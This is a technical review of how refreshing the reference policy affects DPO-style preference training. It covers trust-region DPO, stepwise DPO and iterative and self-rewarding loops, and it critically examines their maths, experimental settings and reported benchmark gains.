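During DPO training, the probability of the better response $y_w$ usually falls, along with that of the worse response $y_l$. The loss can still decrease because it depends only on the margin. If the log-probability of $y_w$ drops by 5 and that of $y_l$ drops by 15, the margin grows by 10 and the loss decreases. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which no labeller has judged. Gorbatovski and colleagues associate this shift with over-optimization in training on fixed datasets.

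Their explanation for why the leak continues concerns the shape of the loss. Let $s=-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so that $\sigma(s)$ is the weight of a pair in the gradient. The loss has the second derivative

$$\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s)\,\nabla^2_\theta s+\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))\,\nabla_\theta s\,(\nabla_\theta s)^{\top}\big].$$

On the first step, $s=0$ and the two factors in front are 0.5 and 0.25. When a pair reaches $s=-3$, both factors are below 0.05 and the loss for that pair is nearly flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that once the loss has flattened, a model that has begun to lower the probability of good responses can't easily reverse this. Copying the trained model into the reference sets $s$ back to zero and restores the curvature.

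The argument has a gap, because a refresh can make a pair's gradient larger but can't change its direction. The gradient for one pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta$, and the reference affects only the factor $\sigma(s)$. If training on a pair was lowering the probability of its better response, a refresh would strengthen that effect.

A refresh does, however, change how heavily training weights each pair. Late in a run with a frozen reference, the pairs with the most weight are those on which the policy has gained least over the reference, and these probably include many mislabelled ones. A refresh gives every pair the same weight again. That could explain a benefit, but Gorbatovski and colleagues propose a different mechanism.

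The curvature argument is even weaker for IPO and KTO. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that IPO's second derivative contains a term that does not shrink as training converges, and for KTO they rely on experiments alone. They also point out that a smaller $\beta$ keeps $\sigma(s)$ close to one half without any refresh, so experiments are needed to determine whether refreshing works better than lowering $\beta$.

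### The toy decision problem

The first experiment uses a small decision problem from 2024 work by Rafailov and others on over-optimization. A recurrent network with three hidden units chooses among three actions at each state until it reaches the end. Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) to imitate three trajectories, then for 200 epochs on a single preference pair made from two of those trajectories. They counted the other seven possible trajectories as outside the data, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

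With plain DPO and IPO, some probability leaked to trajectories outside the pair. With refreshed references ($\alpha=0.6$ or $\tau=8$), the preferred trajectory gained probability and the trajectories outside the pair lost it. Plain KTO did not leak probability, so the toy problem provides no evidence for or against TR-KTO.

This supports the claim about leakage, but the toy problem can't test the other way over-optimization happens, because its only label is correct. The policy should put all its probability on the preferred trajectory, and repeated refreshes lead it there. If labels sometimes favoured bad responses, the same process would also strengthen the mistakes.

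### Dialogue and summarization

Gorbatovski and colleagues next trained models from the open Pythia family, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, on two datasets. One contains dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other contains the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. For each of 500 test prompts per setting, GPT-4 compared the refreshed model's answer with the plain method's and picked the better one or called a tie.

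With $\tau=512$, hard updates won more comparisons than they lost in 15 of 18 combinations of loss, model size and dataset. Soft updates with $\alpha=0.6$ did so in only 10 of 18. Gorbatovski and colleagues highlight the gains from hard updates on summarization with the 6.9-billion-parameter model:

| | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO against DPO | 49.4% | 41.0% |
| TR-IPO against IPO | 52.5% | 38.2% |
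| TR-KTO against KTO | 50.8% | 35.8% |

The paper's headline improvements of 8.4, 14.3 and 15 points are the differences between these columns.

The listed training settings make these summarization results hard to interpret. One epoch over 73,396 examples at a batch size of 128 takes about 573 steps, so a reference that updates every 512 steps changes only once, near the end. Until then the run is identical to the plain method. The learning rate falls linearly, and if it reaches zero, the steps after the refresh account for only about 1% of the summed learning rate. So little training seems unlikely to produce a 15-point gap. Either the listed settings do not match these runs, or much of the difference comes from something other than the refresh. Training on the larger dialogue set takes about 1,256 steps, so the reference changes only twice.

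More frequent refreshes did worse on these models. On summarization with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO won 152 comparisons and lost 298 at $\tau=64$, and won 95 and lost 377 at $\alpha=0.8$. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried eight values of $\alpha$ on that task, and only 0.6 gave a statistically significant win. Its p-value was 0.049, which would not remain significant after correcting for the eight values tried. The dialogue result at the same setting is much firmer, with a p-value of 0.0007.

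### Llama 3

A second set of experiments used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. In one setting, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 208,000 dialogues and then on 61,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. In the other, they started from Meta's instruction-tuned model, generated eight responses to each prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. They tested the models from both settings on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder user prompts that GPT-4 also judges. The figures are win rates in per cent, with $\alpha=0.8$ for soft updates and $\tau=32$ for hard ones.

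| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.5 | 3.2 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
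| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| TR-KTO, soft | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, hard | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

These runs refreshed the reference often. At 128 pairs per batch, one epoch takes about 478 steps, so $\tau=32$ replaces the reference 14 times.

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the plain methods' scores on these benchmarks from a 2024 paper by Meng and colleagues, whose setup they replicated, and did not run those methods themselves. Their own sweep over $\alpha$ gives a rough check on these scores, because the refreshed methods turn into the plain ones as $\alpha$ approaches zero. At $\alpha=0.1$, TR-DPO scored 17.2 and TR-IPO 15.1 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 18.2 and 14.4 reported for DPO and IPO. TR-KTO scored 18.0, well above the 14.2 reported for KTO. The KTO baseline may therefore be too low, perhaps by more than the gain the table shows for TR-KTO from the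 base model.

The choice of judge matters more, because in the base setting GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged the results. A model that has moved far towards GPT-4's preferences, including the flawed ones, will score well with GPT-4 as judge, so this test can't detect over-optimization of the labels. TR-DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 is about 9 points in the base setting but only about 3 in the instruction-tuned setting, where a different model chose the pairs. The two settings differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Gorbatovski and colleagues themselves question whether automatic evaluation by GPT-4 suits this purpose.

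Refreshing the reference mostly changed how GPT-4 rated the answers and had little effect on how many questions the models got right. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, the models trained from the base checkpoint averaged 71.2% with DPO, 71.1% with soft updates and 71.3% with hard updates. In the instruction-tuned setting, the averages were 75.7%, 76.1% and 75.7%.

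### Quality at equal divergence

The experiment most relevant to a moving reference compares models at the same distance from the starting checkpoint. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia model on the dialogue data at several values of $\beta$, with and without refreshes, and measured each result's KL divergence from that checkpoint. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

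At small divergences, the plain and refreshed methods scored about the same. As the divergence grew, the plain methods' scores began to fall earlier, and the refreshed methods reached a higher peak. This pattern held for all three losses, and also when Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against the diversity of the answers.

They also compared plain DPO at $\beta=0.01$ with TR-DPO at $\beta=0.03$, which ended at the same divergence. TR-DPO gave higher probabilities to both the better and the worse responses in the dataset, so less probability had leaked to responses outside it. They conclude that preventing this leak matters more than lowering the probability of the worse responses.

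If training were exact, these curves would coincide, because refreshing at one $\beta$ and training once at a smaller $\beta$ lead to the same family of policies. The gap means the benefit comes from the path imperfect training takes. This is the paper's best evidence for refreshing the reference over weakening the penalty, but it comes from one small model, 150 prompts and a single automated judge.

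TR-DPO models also broke down at extreme settings. With soft updates at $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.01$, they repeated words, which made their answers unusually long. At other settings, their answers were generally shorter than DPO's at comparable divergence.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested the trained models against two automated jailbreak attacks, which write prompts to make a model produce content it should refuse. ReNeLLM succeeded on every prompt against every model. The best single GPTFuzz template succeeded on 97% of questions against DPO, 99% against TR-DPO with soft updates and 98% with hard ones. TR-KTO was slightly more resistant than KTO, with success rates of 94% to 96% compared with 99%. Xiao and colleagues describe trust-region DPO as allowing "safe and continuous policy deviation", but these results don't support the word "safe". Gorbatovski and colleagues treat jailbreak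 robustness as a separate problem, and with success rates this close to 100%, the tests could not have revealed a loss of robustness anyway.

### How the target margin grows on a fixed dataset

IPO makes the effect of refreshing easy to count, because its loss on a pair is lowest at a definite point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With a frozen reference, the policy should end with a margin exactly $1/(2\beta)$ nats above that of the starting checkpoint. At $\beta=0.01$, the value for the Pythia runs, that is 50 nats. A hard update then makes the policy's margin the new reference margin, and the loss is lowest another 50 nats higher. If training converges before each refresh, the margin at the end of the $k$-th stretch is

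$$\Delta_k=\Delta_0+\frac{k}{2\beta}.$$

This is another form of the accumulated tilt. The dialogue runs had two refreshes, so they had three stretches, for a total of 150 nats. The Llama runs had fifteen stretches.

DPO has no finite target for a pair with a single label, so a refresh does not add a fixed amount to the margin. The margin's growth is slowed mainly by the pair's shrinking gradient weight, and every refresh raises that weight again.

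Each pair appeared only once in these runs, so refreshing the reference did not make the model train on the same label again. But the later pairs came from the same collection and the same labeller as the earlier ones. If that labeller favours long answers, the model learns to write longer ones before the refresh, and its later changes are measured from that new length.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) contains a similar warning about DPO over several rounds. Updates may continue in a biased direction once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor.

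With soft updates the reference follows close behind the policy, and there is no point at which training would come to rest. Suppose that each step adds $v$ nats to a pair's margin. Treating the blend of weights as a blend of log-probabilities, the gap $d$ between the policy's margin and the reference's settles where $d=(1-\alpha)(d+v)$, which gives

$$d=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,v.$$

If the blend happens at every step, as Gorbatovski and colleagues specify, the gap between the policy and the reference at $\alpha=0.8$ is only a quarter of one step's progress. For IPO at $\beta=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the policy would have to add 75 nats to the margin at every step to hold the target gap of 50 nats. If the policy stopped moving, the reference would catch up, the gap would close and the loss would again push the policy to widen it.

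When the gap in DPO is near zero, every pair keeps a weight near one half, so the loss raises the probability of better responses and lowers that of worse ones with nearly constant force. The repeated words from TR-DPO at $\beta=0.01$ look like the failure Rafailov and colleagues saw when they trained without the weight that shrinks as the gap grows.

The loss no longer determines where training ends, so the endpoint depends on the length of the run and the learning rate. Every language-model run in the paper lasted one epoch, with a learning rate that peaked at $10^{-6}$ and then fell. Refreshing more often than every 16 steps, or blending at $\alpha=0.9$, made training and generation unstable even within that epoch. The best $\tau$ was 512 for Pythia on both tasks and 32 for Llama with TR-DPO. On a larger dataset, the same setting produces more refreshes and a larger total tilt. Gorbatovski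 and colleagues call for update intervals that adapt to the data.

Early stopping is thus what limits how far the model goes. It can work, but only if the developer has a measure of quality that does not share the errors of the training labels. Otherwise the run will stop too late.

### Stepwise DPO

The reference can also be refreshed more slowly, by splitting the preference data into non-overlapping parts and training on them in turn. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) run ordinary DPO on the first part, then use the resulting model as both the reference and the starting point for the next part.

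They wanted a better reference. In a preliminary test, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models with different references and averaged each model's scores on four standard multiple-choice benchmarks. With each model's own starting checkpoint as the reference, the averages were 68.87 and 68.41. With another 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through DPO as the reference, they were 70.13 and 69.72. Using a 70-billion-parameter model that had not been through DPO gave a lower average than the starting checkpoint in one case and a slightly higher one in the other.

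Kim and colleagues interpret the reference's margin as a lower bound that the trained model learns to exceed, so a better-trained reference raises that bound. To raise it gradually, they ordered the data from easy to hard, by how often the starting model already favoured the better response. They trained SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, first on about 12,000 pairs and then on about 60,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

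| SOLAR 10.7B | Average of four benchmarks | TruthfulQA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 69.51 | 58.80 |
| DPO on all the data | 72.67 | 67.90 |
| Stepwise, random split | 72.56 | 67.81 |
| Stepwise, easy to hard | 74.31 | 72.45 |

Stepwise DPO beat ordinary DPO by 1.64 points, but only when the data was ordered from easy to hard. With a random split, the reference changed in the same way but the gain disappeared, so refreshing alone did not help here. The order of the data may explain the whole gain, or ordering and refreshing may help only in combination. A run with the same order and a frozen reference would have shown which. Most of the gain also came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

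The paper also reports how the average margin on the UltraFeedback pairs changed with training. It was $-38.6$ for the starting checkpoint, which strongly favoured the worse responses, $-25.1$ after DPO on the other dataset, and $84.35$ after DPO on UltraFeedback itself. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference of about 109 nats between the two DPO models to overfitting and warn against using an overfitted model as a reference for data it has already seen. A developer who refreshes the reference between epochs would do exactly that, and the second epoch would start from a reference margin of about 84 nats.

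### Evidence from 2026

Few experiments isolate the effect of the refresh, and one that does found it to be small. *TUR-DPO* (2026) uses a modified DPO loss that gives less weight to uncertain pairs and adds a score for how well a response's reasoning holds together. It compares a frozen reference with a moving average that keeps 99.5% of the old reference at each step, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The moving average scored 62.8 against 62.4 on grade-school mathematics problems and 45.1 against 44.7 on open question answering. Calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was also slightly lower with the moving average, at 0.087 against 0.094 and 0.096 against 0.102.

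This is not a replication of trust-region DPO, because the averaged reference lags the policy by about 200 steps, compared with less than one step for trust-region DPO at $\alpha=0.6$. Slow averaging seems to be a mild stabilizer. The paper recommends it when available, though a fixed reference remains competitive.

There is stronger theoretical support, but for a different kind of training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that samples its own responses and receives a reward for each, instead of learning from a fixed set of pairs. The paper defines a policy's response coverage as the average number of samples it needs to produce a response with the highest reward. In one constructed case, the starting model produces a best response in at least one sample in six, yet plain gradient ascent on the reward can make that response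 exponentially rare. The average reward still rises throughout, because other good responses gain probability first. Once the best response is almost gone, the gradient towards it vanishes and training stalls for an exponentially long time.

A fixed KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. Ending within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward requires a penalty coefficient no larger than roughly $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that weak starts to pull the policy back only after coverage has collapsed. The alternative is to keep a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. Each stage is then easy to solve, and together the stages still reach the highest reward. Huang and colleagues prove this for models that train only a final layer on top of frozen features.

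Their result shows how refreshing the reference can differ from using a small fixed $\beta$ even though both have the same optimum. The gradient steps follow different paths, and one path can stall. That fits the gap between Gorbatovski and colleagues' curves, but the mechanism can't be the same, because DPO's fixed pairs include the better response however rarely the model would produce it.

The proof also assumes the reward is correct. In the earlier example with three responses, the exploit has the highest reward, so by this definition it is optimal, and an algorithm that preserves coverage would find it efficiently.

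## The case for taking each round's result as the next reference

Trust-region DPO updates the reference policy while training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Iterative DPO updates it between rounds, each time collecting new pairs from the current model.

### The loop

One round has four steps.

1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A labeller picks a better and a worse response. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists people, a stronger model and the trained model itself as possible labellers. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer.
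3. DPO training starts from the weights of $\pi_t$ and produces $\pi_{t+1}$.
4. $\pi_{t+1}$ takes over from $\pi_t$, and the loop repeats.

In each round, the current model can write the responses, supply the starting weights and serve as the reference. A developer can use it for the first two and still keep $\pi_0$ as the reference, so a good result for the whole loop is not by itself evidence that updating the reference helps.

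### The argument for matching everything to the current model

Fresh pairs contrast responses that the current model actually writes, so each label bears on a choice that the model still faces. Such pairs may also be easier to learn from. The DPO gradient on a pair is proportional to

$$\frac{\nabla\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)}-\frac{\nabla\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)}.$$

If the worse response has become very rare, dividing by its tiny probability inflates the gradient term for that response. Xiong and colleagues argue that training then mostly unlearns the worse response and does little for the better one. Neither response is so rare when the current model has just written both. In their early runs, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ destroyed the model's reasoning within a few steps, while fresh samples with a rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ or $4\times10^{-7}$ improved it. They credit both the fresh samples and the lower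 rate, but the runs do not separate the two effects.

The loop also breaks one large problem into small ones. Labels are informative about responses similar to the labelled ones, and a penalty towards $\pi_t$ keeps the next model's responses close to those. In the three-response example, three exact rounds raise the probability of the good response from 0.099 to 0.604, but no single round multiplies it by more than 2.3. A trainer that attempted the whole change at once would rely on samples in which the good response makes up a tenth, whereas it makes up 43% of the samples in the third round. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) applies this reasoning to a set of 790,000 mathematics problems, using about 160,000 per round because collecting solutions to all of them for a single round makes shifts in the policy harder to avoid.

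Neither point settles the choice of reference, because a developer could sample from $\pi_t$ and still penalise distance from $\pi_0$. The argument for moving the reference too is that the gradient fades once the policy's margin is well above the reference's. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which presents a training recipe for models that take images as well as text, gives this as its reason for refreshing the reference between stages. Its later stages deliberately include good responses that the original reference would almost never produce, and the gradient on them would vanish if that reference were kept.

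The fading gradient is also a reason to keep the reference fixed. In DPO, $\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}))$ is the policy's predicted probability that the labeller will prefer $y_w$, and the gradient fades as this probability approaches 1. Refreshing the reference resets the probability to 50%, so the next round trains the policy on the same preference again. This helps if the earlier round stopped before the policy had fully learned the preference, but otherwise it only tilts the policy further.

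### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a model to label its own answers. They started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta. Supervised training on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of judging produced $M_1$. A separate, fixed chat model then wrote new prompts, and $M_1$ answered each one four times.

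$M_1$ then graded its own answers out of five, using a prompt that allotted one point each to relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers averaged three gradings because single scores varied. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, discarded ties, and ran DPO at $\beta=0.1$ on the resulting 3,964 pairs to get $M_2$. $M_2$ then wrote and graded its own answers, producing 6,942 pairs to train $M_3$. The first of the paper's three iterations is supervised training, so only the other two are rounds of preference training.

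| | Supervised baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) | – | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings as a judge (%) | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Science questions, ARC-Challenge (%) | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Grade-school maths, GSM8K (%) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Factual questions, NQ (%) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

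GPT-4 graded the first two rows. It preferred $M_2$ to $M_1$ on 55.5% of prompts and $M_1$ on 11.7%. It preferred $M_3$ to $M_2$ on 47.7% and $M_2$ on 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer, and ranked the models in the same order.

The more ambitious claim was that the model became a better judge as it trained, so that each round got better labels than the last. Most of that improvement came from the supervised examples of judging. The two DPO rounds added 1.7 and 1.3 points of agreement with people on a test set of 541 examples, and gains that small could be due to chance. Scores on the three knowledge and reasoning tests in the table fell in both DPO rounds. The answers had also more than doubled in length by $M_3$, which may have affected the ratings, according to the paper.

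The loop also depended on a model from another company. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the new answers with the previous ones on 253 validation prompts, and the researchers used the results to stop each round early. This limited how far each round went, regardless of the reference.

The main text gives each round's starting weights and the value of $\beta$ but does not name the reference, which was probably the model that the round started from. A later paper by an overlapping team describes its own method as a simpler instance of self-rewarding training and uses the previous round's model as the reference. It lists three differences between the two methods, and the choice of reference is not one of them. If the earlier method also used the previous round's model, its two rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would have had an effective $\beta$ of at least roughly 0.05 had they reached their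 exact optimum, which is a modest amount of accumulation. The experiment can't show what ten such rounds would do, and Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary for this reason among others.

### Iterative reasoning preference optimization

Self-rewarding helped little with mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds by having the model judge each reasoning step separately. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), from a team that overlaps with the original self-rewarding one, takes a simpler route and replaces the judge with an answer key. The researchers trained the chat version of Llama 2 70B on about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with one solution that had the right final answer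 and one that had a wrong answer.

The loss uses the previous round's model $M_t$ as the reference, with $\beta=0.1$, and adds a second term that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. After one round, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% with this term and 61.8% without it. The team repeated the experiment on science questions and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) |
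|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

To check whether the gains came only from having more pairs, Pang and colleagues ran a single round on twice as many. It scored 74.8%, against 78.0% for two rounds, so iterating helped more than doubling the data. But the second round changed the samples, the starting weights and the reference together, and no run kept $M_0$ as the reference, so the test cannot separate their effects.

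The answer key also makes this loop train on fewer problems as the model improves. If every sampled solution to a problem is correct, there is no wrong one to pair it with, and the problem drops out of the round. On the science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then to 5,000. Pang and colleagues partly countered this decline by raising the sampling temperature in later rounds, which makes the model's choices more random, in the hope of finding more mistakes. With a judge that scores answers on a scale, there is nearly always a best and a worst answer, so a loop like self-rewarding keeps changing the model even after the answers are all good.

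Matching the answer key is only a proxy for sound reasoning. The science questions usually have four options, so a random guess is right about a quarter of the time, and training then rewards whatever reasoning came before it. Accuracy rose despite this flaw in the training signal. Xiong and colleagues had a related problem in their own experiments, where models gave memorised final answers after faulty reasoning. They removed solutions in which the model ignored a code error just before giving its final answer.

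### The two references compared

The maths-agent study by Xiong and colleagues is the most direct comparison of the two references. Their models solve problems over up to six turns, writing Python code and reading its output. Xiong and colleagues derive a DPO loss that masks the code's output, since the model did not write it. The derivation assumes that what the model wrote fully determines that output. If a person or another model supplied unpredictable replies, the loss would need another term, and omitting it would bias the result.

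They then set out two objectives, the expected reward minus a KL penalty towards $\pi_0$ and the expected reward alone. The same algorithm can target either one. It targets the penalised objective if $\pi_0$ stays the reference in every round, and the unpenalised one if each round takes the last round's policy as its reference, as in mirror descent. They expect the fixed reference to protect performance on other tasks and the updated one to do better on the task in training.

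The experiments used 60,000 training prompts, split into three separate sets, one per round. In each round, the current model wrote 20 solutions per prompt and the previous model wrote 10. Filtering left 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round. The main comparison used Gemma 1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google.

| Gemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.5 | 46.1 |
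| Refreshed reference, β = 0.1, round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| Refreshed reference, β = 0.1, round 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Refreshed reference, β = 0.1, round 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Refreshed reference, β = 0.01, final | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Refreshed reference, β = 0.5, final | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Fixed reference, β = 0.1, final | 79.9 | 48.0 |

The model trained with the refreshed reference scored 4.0 points higher on GSM8K and 3.2 points higher on MATH. The test sets have 1,319 and 5,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain these gaps, but the study reports only one training run of each kind. Xiong and colleagues suggest that refreshing suits mathematics because the reward is more accurate there than in chat, and because correct solutions are a small part of what the model could write, so diversity matters less.

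Both runs begin with $\pi_0$ as the reference, so their first rounds should be equivalent. The refreshed run scored 81.5 and 49.1 after that round, but the fixed-reference run ended lower on both tests. A penalty towards $\pi_0$ would explain small gains in later rounds, but not a loss. The drop is only about as large as the sampling error, so it may be chance. Even so, two more rounds of data do not appear to have improved the fixed-reference model, which points to fading gradients or some other training problem as much as to a different objective.

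The test also used only one value of $\beta$ for the fixed reference. By the accumulated-tilt calculation, three refreshed rounds at $\beta=0.1$ have the same target policy as a fixed reference at $\beta=0.033$. The study did not include that comparison, so its result may mainly show that 0.1 was too strong a penalty for these tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared models at equal divergence, but within one run and on dialogue.

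The labels further weaken the link between the reference and the objective, because an answer key makes the correct answer win every comparison. DPO therefore has no finite target margin with either reference, and how far the model moves depends largely on when training stops. In these experiments, the best checkpoint usually came between 150 and 600 steps into a round, and the researchers chose it using 1,000 held-out prompts. Switching references therefore changed the strength of the training updates more than their target.

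Refreshing the reference made the samples more alike, while the share of correct solutions among them rose from 47% to 76% over the three rounds. At $\beta=0.01$ the first round gained the most, but later rounds gained less, apparently because the model had stopped producing varied solutions to learn from. Sampling only from the current model gave 83.1% and 49.5%, lower than sampling from a mixture of the current and previous models, and its MATH score did not improve in the third round. The previous model was therefore still useful as a source of data after it was no longer the reference.

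Another measurement fits the view that preference training changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce. Xiong and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of $n$ sampled solutions was right. Preference training raised the share of problems solved when $n$ was small, but above 16 samples the models with and without it did about equally well.

The study tested performance only on benchmarks that resemble the training problems, and its claim that a fixed reference protects other abilities rests on earlier work. The theoretical guarantee mostly concerns the penalised objective with a fixed reference, while the best experimental results come from the objective with a dynamic reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites the comparison as showing that a dynamic reference is superior, but one model at one penalty strength on two mathematics tests is too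 little evidence to establish that.

### What other recipes do

Published recipes differ, and some do not say clearly which reference they use. The 2024 pseudo-feedback paper uses the previous round's policy as each round's reference "instead of the original base model". The iterative DPO baseline in *REBEL* also samples from the current policy and updates relative to it. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper on image generators, tests several references, including the initial model and the last checkpoint. It objects that a fixed initial model confines exploration to an area set by $\beta$, although the penalty is meant to do this. For chat, Xiong and colleagues point to two earlier iterative recipes that kept $\pi_0$ as the reference throughout and still improved from round to round.

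Among recipes from 2025 and 2026, the multimodal one updates its reference between curriculum stages. *TPMM-DPO* describes the previous round's model as the typical reference in iterative DPO. *LegalDrill* (2026), on legal reasoning in small models, describes several rounds of DPO but defines the reference as fixed. It describes updating the model that generates the data and does not mention replacing the reference, though "fixed" could mean fixed within a round.

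*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests whether repeated training amplifies a persona, such as misanthropy, in a 4-billion-parameter model. Each cycle uses its starting model as the reference. In one version, that is the previous cycle's result, and in the other, every cycle restarts from the initial model. The restarted version showed no amplification for either of the two personas reported. Restarting resets both the weights and the reference, so earlier cycles can influence the result only through the data.

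| Recipe | Reference in each new round | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | probably the previous round's model | the model's own grades |
| Pang and colleagues | previous round's model | answer key |
| Xiong and colleagues | previous round's model, with $\pi_0$ as a comparison | answer key |
| *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* | previous round's model | automatic pseudo feedback |
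| *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* | previous stage's model | preference pairs in stages |
| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* | previous cycle's model, or the initial model when restarting | persona-based pairs |
| *LegalDrill* | described as fixed | preference data from the current model's interactions |

### When the reward is the model's own probability

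In self-rewarding training, the labels change with the model, so the tilt no longer grows by the same amount each round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a simplified version in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t=\log\pi_t$. The reference is also the current model. Putting both into the closed form gives

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_t}{\beta}\right)=\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta},\qquad \pi_T\propto\pi_0^{\,(1+1/\beta)^T}.$$

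Each round raises the distribution to a power and rescales it, so likely responses become more likely at the expense of the rest, but the ranking of responses never changes. At $\beta=1$ each round squares the distribution, which doubles the power on $\pi_0$. If the starting model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers, the split becomes about 69/31 after one round and 84/16 after two.

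| Round | Power on $\pi_0$ | Favoured answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

If the reward had stayed at $\log\pi_0$, the power after three rounds would be 4 instead of 8, because the powers add when only the reference is updated and multiply when the reward is updated too. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the 60% answer is wrong, three rounds cut the correct answer's share from 40% to 4%. Raising the probabilities to the eighth power is equivalent to sampling whole responses from the starting model at a temperature of one eighth, so the exact process adds no information that $\pi_0$ lacked.

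The paper uses $\beta$ inconsistently. Its main objective multiplies the KL penalty by $1/\beta$, which would give a power of $1+\beta$, but its training loss and appendix derivation use the opposite convention and give $1+1/\beta$, as above. The two powers are equal only at $\beta=1$. The main theorem requires $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ or smaller, where $n$ is the number of examples per round, and this makes sense only with the appendix's convention. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, $\beta$ would be at most 0.01 and the power at least 101, so one exact round would turn a 60/40 split into near certainty.

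The theorem bounds how often the final model lacks confidence in its own first choice. If $y_T^*$ is the final model's most likely response to a prompt, then with high probability

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*|x)\le1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}\,\sqrt{\kappa_0}.$$

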